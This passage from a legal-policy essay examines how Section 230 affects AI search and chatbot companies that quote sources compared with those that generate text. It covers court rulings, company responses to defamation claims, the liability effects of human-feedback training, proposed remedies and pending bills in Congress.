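Critics criticised the ruling's practical effect. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law protects speech mainly by ending bad cases early, and that the ruling exposes websites to the "duck-bites" that Judge Kozinski warned about in *Roommates.com*. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that Meta can afford a long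 defence but many smaller services cannot. She expects some of them to remove users' posts to avoid the expense. An AI search tool could do something similar by dropping a blog from its index as soon as Alder complained, whether or not the blog was right. EFF also argues that the ruling contradicts the court's earlier ones. Nguyen conceded that some of those had used the phrase "immunity from suit", but said none had considered whether a company could appeal early.

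Suppose, in the model, that early appeals would have ended half of the surviving suits against the quoting company before discovery. Leaving aside the cost of the appeals, the company's expected cost per suit would have been $85,000 instead of $120,000. Losing the chance to appeal early therefore costs it $35,000 per suit, a tenth of the original $350,000 advantage. A company that paraphrases might lose more, since judges are more likely to disagree about its claim to immunity.

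Companies had no settled right to these appeals before the ruling. The Ninth Circuit had never decided whether to allow them, and the Tenth Circuit had refused to in 2016. A defendant can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, though Meta's one request in this litigation failed. State courts follow their own rules on appeals, so the decision does not govern *Starbuck* in Delaware or Wolf River's case in Minnesota. Most of the value of immunity comes from the first motion, which the ruling does not affect.

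The judges denied the appeal and Meta's request to pause the first trial. Jury selection was due to begin two days later, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026).

### What companies have done

Google put AI Overviews above the results instead of staying with featured snippets, and it kept showing the overviews after Wolf River sued in March 2025. This suggests that Section 230 did not strongly influence design.

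This choice makes sense under the model, because a few extra lawsuits at $350,000 each are a small expense if customers prefer the product. Worledge and colleagues found that people rated freely written answers as much more useful than copied snippets. Paraphrasing may also reduce a company's copyright exposure. Section 230 may still have influenced Google, which might have moved faster or written more freely if the law had protected generated text too.

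OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The ChatGPT that Riehl used could not open a link, while later versions search the web and cite what they find. This looks more like what Henderson and colleagues predicted, but OpenAI had other good reasons for it. Retrieval lets a model answer questions about recent events, and it reduces errors. ChatGPT gave Riehl an accurate summary when it had the text and invented one when it did not. Google and OpenAI both ended up paraphrasing sources with citations. The wish for a useful and reasonably accurate product explains both companies' moves, whereas Section 230 explains only OpenAI's.

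Better evidence would be a company that switched to exact quotation only where the legal risk was high, such as in answers about crimes by named people. No company is publicly known to have done this. Companies' known responses to legal threats have mostly been narrower than this.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation. These names suggest that OpenAI was responding to defamation complaints, although privacy requests might explain other blocked names. Such a block is easy to add and stops the system from repeating the accusation, but it also stops the system from giving true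 information about that person or anyone else with the same name.

In November 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where people could ask it questions, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a rape accusation against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma, a small model for developers, to answer factual questions from consumers. Developers could still use it in their own software. Blackburn had influence over technology law, and her complaint came about a week after Robby Starbuck sued Google, so political pressure may have mattered at least as much as the fear of damages.

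Meta settled with Starbuck in August 2025 over false statements by its chatbot. Quinn Emanuel reports that Meta agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI, but the terms are secret and there is no evidence that Meta's system began to quote more. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) lists Character.AI among the companies that have settled. Character.AI made a larger change in November 2025, when it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The decision followed lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and pressure from regulators. It concerned who could use the product, and quoting sources would not have addressed the parents' complaints.

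A lawsuit does not always lead a company to fix even the disputed statement. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to James Keene's amended complaint, an AI Overview still described him as serving a life sentence in a North Carolina prison on 15 June 2026, about nine months after his case against Google reached federal court. If the allegation is true, Google either could not reliably stop the error or did not think it worth the effort.

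Insurers may have more influence over smaller companies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for them, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) appeared alongside a July headline about insurers' growing interest in AI exclusions. A startup with such an exclusion could have to pay its own legal fees and any damages. It would then have a reason to quote if its insurer covered copied passages but not generated ones. However, an exclusion might also apply to a system that uses a generative model only to choose which passage to copy.

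## Whether the law should reward quotation, and proposals to change it

Section 230 affects who pays when an AI answer is false, even if few companies have changed their designs because of it. Whether the law should protect quotation more than generation depends on who could have prevented the harm and who can be held responsible for it.

When an AI tool quotes a blogger's false accusation against Alder Roofing and links to the blog, the homeowner can open the page and judge how reliable it looks. Alder can ask the blogger for a retraction or sue him. Henderson and colleagues expect that if a quoting system is immune, any liability will probably fall on whoever first posted the falsehood. A successful suit against the blogger may also get the post taken down, so that other systems stop finding it.

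If a model makes up the accusation, the homeowner has no page to check, Alder has no blogger to sue, and only the company can stop the error from happening again. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), Carson, who leads the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told a Senate committee that an AI company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the parameters it runs with. He considers the company responsible "in significant measure" for the resulting content.

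These are good reasons to prefer quotation, but they depend on the tool identifying its source, which Section 230 does not require. A tool that printed the blogger's sentence without a name or a link could claim the same immunity. The source may also be impossible to find or unable to pay damages. An accusation on a blog with forty readers does little harm until an AI tool repeats it to thousands of people, and under *Zeran* the tool's operator can keep repeating it after Alder complains.

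### How improving a model can weaken the defence

Henderson and colleagues object that the law may protect a company for doing nothing to prevent harm. For example, a company whose system copies passages encouraging suicide from other people's websites may have immunity because it wrote none of the words. If it instead trains a model to give more careful answers, it may lose that immunity and be liable whenever the training fails.

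The problem arises from the way companies use human feedback:

1. The developer trains a model on a large collection of text, nearly all of it by other people. If the model repeats something from that text, the developer can at least argue that someone else provided it.
2. The developer pays contractors to write good answers to sample questions, such as a careful reply to someone who mentions suicide. It trains the model to imitate them, so some of the writing behind the model's output is now the company's own.
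3. Contractors compare answers that the model has generated and mark the better ones, following the company's instructions. The developer uses these ratings to adjust the model, which changes its answers even on subjects the contractors never saw.
4. When an answer harms someone, the plaintiff can cite the instructions, examples and ratings as evidence that the company was responsible "in part" for developing it.

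By the third step, the developer looks more like a magazine that hires writers than a message board. Henderson and colleagues think ratings that users provide without the company's direction might not count against it. But a company that relies on its users gives up control over quality. In 2016, users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into producing a large amount of harmful speech. Directing the ratings is therefore a safer way to train a model, but it puts the company at greater risk of losing Section 230's protection.

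Feedback can also hurt a company after it has lost immunity. If OpenAI paid people to write examples that stopped ChatGPT from inventing crimes by a particular politician, the politician's lawyers could use the examples to show that OpenAI knew about the error, which would help them prove actual malice. But the same work helps a company show that it took reasonable care, as OpenAI did in *Walters*.

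Congress passed Section 230 to solve a similar problem, after the court in *Stratton Oakmont* treated Prodigy as a publisher because it tried to moderate its message boards. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a law meant to encourage such efforts may now discourage them. But they also note that human feedback tends to make a model worse at estimating how likely its answers are to be right, so a law that rewarded every use of such feedback could encourage confident mistakes.

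### When there is immunity to lose

A company whose chatbot generates freely usually has little immunity under Section 230, so it loses almost none by hiring contractors. If their work prevents harmful answers, it also prevents lawsuits. The objection therefore matters mainly for companies that quote, paraphrase faithfully or run models that recite existing text.

Even for them, training should end the immunity only if it contributes to what makes an answer unlawful. Suppose contractors teach a model to write "a blogger alleges" instead of stating the blogger's accusation as fact. This makes the answer less damaging to Alder, so a court that followed *Roommates.com* closely would have no reason to deny the company immunity because of their work. A court that adopted the broad reading of *Bouck*, under which new wording is enough to end the immunity, might still deny it.

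The comparison with Prodigy is also incomplete. Prodigy faced liability because it deleted posts, and Section 230 still protects a company that deletes. A quoting system can leave out a forum post that encourages suicide and quote a crisis line's website instead, without losing its immunity. The company takes a legal risk only when it replaces the passage with its own words. Sometimes that is the best response, for instance when a person describes circumstances that no existing page addresses.

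A company in that position could have a strong incentive to keep quoting. In the earlier cost model, which uses invented figures, a suit over quoted text costs the company $120,000 on average and a suit over generated text costs $470,000. A company that switched from quoting to rewriting would therefore have to prevent about 74% of its lawsuits to break even. If rewriting prevented half of them, fewer people would be harmed, but the company's costs would almost double, from $12 million for 100 suits to $23.5 million for 50.

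### Five possible remedies

Congress or the courts could remove this incentive in several ways, which differ in the system designs they would favour and in who would bear the remaining harm.

| Remedy | Design it would favour | Who would bear the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for all generated output | Whatever users like best, probably fluent generation | The injured person |
| No immunity for generative AI | Cautious generation that avoids naming people, or older search software | The company if the plaintiff can prove a claim, otherwise the injured person |
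| Protection for good-faith correction | Systems that filter or soften what they find | The injured person if the correction fails, but the company for statements its model invents |
| Safe harbour for standard practices | Whatever the standard requires, probably retrieval and checking | The injured person if the company complied, otherwise the company |
| Notice and correction | Systems that can find and block a repeated error | The injured person until the complaint, then the company if it ignores it |

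Full immunity would end the penalty for human feedback, since a company could train its model however it liked without losing protection. It would also leave Alder with nobody to sue over an invented accusation, as Volokh pointed out. Supporters could reply that lawsuits would otherwise ruin small companies before the technology matures. Carson thinks Congress granted immunity too early in 1996, when 7% of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist, because it proved very hard to withdraw once the industry had grown. An expiry date would answer part of his objection, but it would not help anyone harmed before the immunity ended.

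A narrower White House proposal, its AI framework, advises states against holding developers responsible for what other people unlawfully do with a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. This might protect a developer when one of Alder's rivals asks a chatbot to write lies about Alder. It applies less clearly when a homeowner asks an innocent question and the model generates a false claim.

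Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took the opposite approach in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993). The Benton Institute's *Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* says it would clarify that immunity does not apply to claims based on generative AI. The bill's official title, which the website Modern Action reproduces, covers claims "related to" generative AI. Under that wording, Alder could argue that a claim over the blogger's exact words is related to generative AI if the company's software uses a language model to choose which passage to copy. If that argument succeeded, the company would gain nothing under Section 230 by quoting instead of paraphrasing.

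Henderson and colleagues worry that a blanket exclusion could make it impossible to offer language models at all, because no technique removes every error. Companies might also build systems that say only flattering things about people or refuse to discuss them, which could hide true information about a sexual predator. But a company without immunity can still win, as OpenAI did in *Walters*, and Henderson and colleagues expect the rules about a defendant's state of mind to protect AI companies from most defamation claims. The exclusion would be as dangerous as they fear only if courts relaxed those rules or legal costs alone drove companies out of the market.

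They would prefer courts to rely more on subsection (c)(2), which protects good-faith moderation. Its list of material ends with "otherwise objectionable", which they read as including false and defamatory speech. They argue that a developer that would not otherwise be liable for its system's design should not become liable for trying in good faith to remove false statements.

Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh argued in 2021 that "otherwise objectionable" covers only the kinds of material that communications law traditionally regulated. Henderson and colleagues reply that the text contains no such limit. A harder problem is that (c)(2) protects restricting access to material, but a model that softens a passage also writes a new one. Henderson and colleagues concede that courts might not extend the protection to a model trained on messages the company had crafted. The proposal would work better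 as a limit on evidence. Alder could sue over a statement that the model invented, but could not use the company's safety training to show that the company was the statement's author.

Henderson and colleagues also propose a safe harbour, a rule protecting companies that follow specified practices. Courts would no longer consider what an AI company knew or intended. The company would be liable for false speech only if it had not designed its system using standard methods of reducing the risk. One such practice might be not to let a search engine answer purely from a generative model when it is presented as searching the internet. For sensitive subjects, such as accusations against named people, the law could encourage exact quotation or answers from models trained with human feedback, without favouring quotation for subjects such as recipes.

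In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) takes a similar approach. He sees chatbots as the next step after search engines and social media, and suggests adapting proposed Section 230 reforms to give AI companies a reason to reduce harmful content without suppressing valuable speech.

A safe harbour depends on the quality of its standard. Large companies could write a standard that they already meet, and the choice of test could decide who passes. The two studies of Google's health overviews disagreed so widely that Google might pass under one method and fail under the other. Carson would address these problems by letting agencies revise the standards and by making safe harbours conditional on review by independent auditors. He also suggests compulsory insurance, priced based on a system's capabilities and risks. If the insurance paid out regardless of fault, it could compensate people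 like Alder's owner even when the company had met the standard.

A notice-and-correction rule would require a company to act after someone reports an error. An operator that quotes the blogger can remove the passage. A chatbot's operator may have nothing to remove, because the model generates each answer afresh. Henderson and colleagues think the approach makes sense for errors that persist, but a company would have to block similar statements in future answers. A crude filter also stops true statements, as OpenAI's apparent blocks on certain names showed. The rule would therefore favour systems whose operators can trace an answer to a particular document, including systems that paraphrase.

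People also abuse such procedures. Henderson and colleagues cite research by Volokh on people who invented lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove information about them. If the blogger's accusation against Alder were true, Alder would have the same reason to complain. The law could require evidence and a sworn statement, or let the company show Alder's reply beside the quotation instead of deleting it. Those safeguards would make false complaints harder but would also slow honest ones.

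### Bills before Congress

In recent years, courts have changed Section 230 more than Congress has. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, complain that judges have steadily "chipped away" at it while politicians talked about reform. But members of the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, have introduced several bills that would affect the advantage Section 230 gives to quotation.

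| Bill | Introduced by | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Durbin and Hawley, 29 September 2025 | Creates federal product liability for AI systems |
| Deepfake Liability Act (H.R. 6334) | Auchincloss and Maloy, 1 December 2025 | Adds generative models to the definition of a content provider and sets conditions on immunity |
| Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act (H.R. 6746) | Hageman, 16 December 2025 | Ends Section 230 on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
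| Sunset Section 230 Act (S. 3546) | Graham, Durbin and eight others, 17 December 2025 | Repeals Section 230 two years after enactment |
| PROTECT Act (H.R. 7045) | Patronis, 13 January 2026 | Repeals Section 230 |

None of the five bills is known to have become law by early December 2026. All were still in committee in May or June, according to the bill trackers Bill Sponsor (*Senate Bill 3546*), PolicySoup (*AI LEAD Act* and *H.R. 7045*), LegiList (*Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*) and Legisletter (*Deepfake Liability Act*). No later action is known. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

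The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has the broadest support of the repeal bills, from five Republican and five Democratic senators. Senator Dick Durbin said it would force technology companies "to come to the table", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The *PROTECT Act* (2026) would also repeal the whole section. Either bill would end the special protection for quotation, so a company that quoted the blogger would have to rely on ordinary defamation law, including the old distinction between publishers and distributors and the constitutional rules about fault. Repeal would also remove (c)(2), so courts could again treat moderation as a reason for liability.

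Representative Harriet Hageman wants Congress to debate Section 230 regularly. Her *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) would have the section expire at the end of 2026, now weeks away, according to the summary on Congress.wiki. Her office says she also wants to replace "otherwise objectionable" in (c)(2) with "unlawful". That would undercut the reading Henderson and colleagues favour, because much of what a company might train a model to avoid, such as advice to eat rocks, is harmful but lawful.

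The *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025) deals most directly with who counts as the provider of AI content. It would extend the phrase "creation or development" in the definition of an information content provider to include "solicitation, encouragement, or the use of a generative model". The Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss (2025) says this puts AI-generated content outside Section 230. The change would apply to every kind of claim, so it would help Alder sue over an invented accusation. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that only chooses which passage to copy, because the company has used a generative model, but arguably not to create or develop the passage.

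The bill's other requirements are narrower. To keep its immunity, a service would need a reasonable process for dealing with cyberstalking and intimate images shared without consent, including fake ones. A person requesting removal would have to confirm under penalty of perjury that they were the victim or were acting for the victim. The service would have to remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Searching for identical copies works for a stored image, but a chatbot seldom produces the same text twice, so a similar rule for defamation would have to cover statements with the same meaning.

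The *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let people sue AI developers for careless or defective design, and its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". For most design claims, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. A person falsely accused by a chatbot could cite a system that quotes as that alternative. But the bill also covers software that makes recommendations, so someone injured by Google's list of things not to do during a seizure might have a claim even though Google quoted its source exactly. A business such as Alder might not be able to sue, because the section on who may bring a case mentions individuals and attorneys general but not companies.

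Carson told the Senate committee that legislation by Hawley and Durbin would make clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, but their AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230. If it passed as written, a company that quoted third-party content could still argue under Section 230 that a claim treated it as the publisher of someone else's words. A company that generated its own text usually could not, so the bill could increase the legal advantage of quotation.

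The bill would also help with part of the human-feedback problem. A company that deploys someone else's model can become liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the model, but a change that "solely reduces or mitigates" a risk does not count. A home-repair website could therefore train a licensed model to avoid unsupported accusations without becoming liable as a developer. The original developer has no equivalent exemption, because the bill treats its fine-tuning as part of the design. Careful training would help the developer answer a negligence claim, but it could still be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

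Other proposals have circulated as drafts. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a "Trump America AI Act", though Roll Call (2026) reported that it had not yet been introduced. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the bill would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of another Senate draft that would impose a duty of care and override state AI laws. A duty of this kind would reward companies for checking their answers, whether they quoted or paraphrased sources.

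In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The bill concerns harm caused by AI agents, so it may not cover ordinary search answers. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and company liability for the Congress that meets in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).
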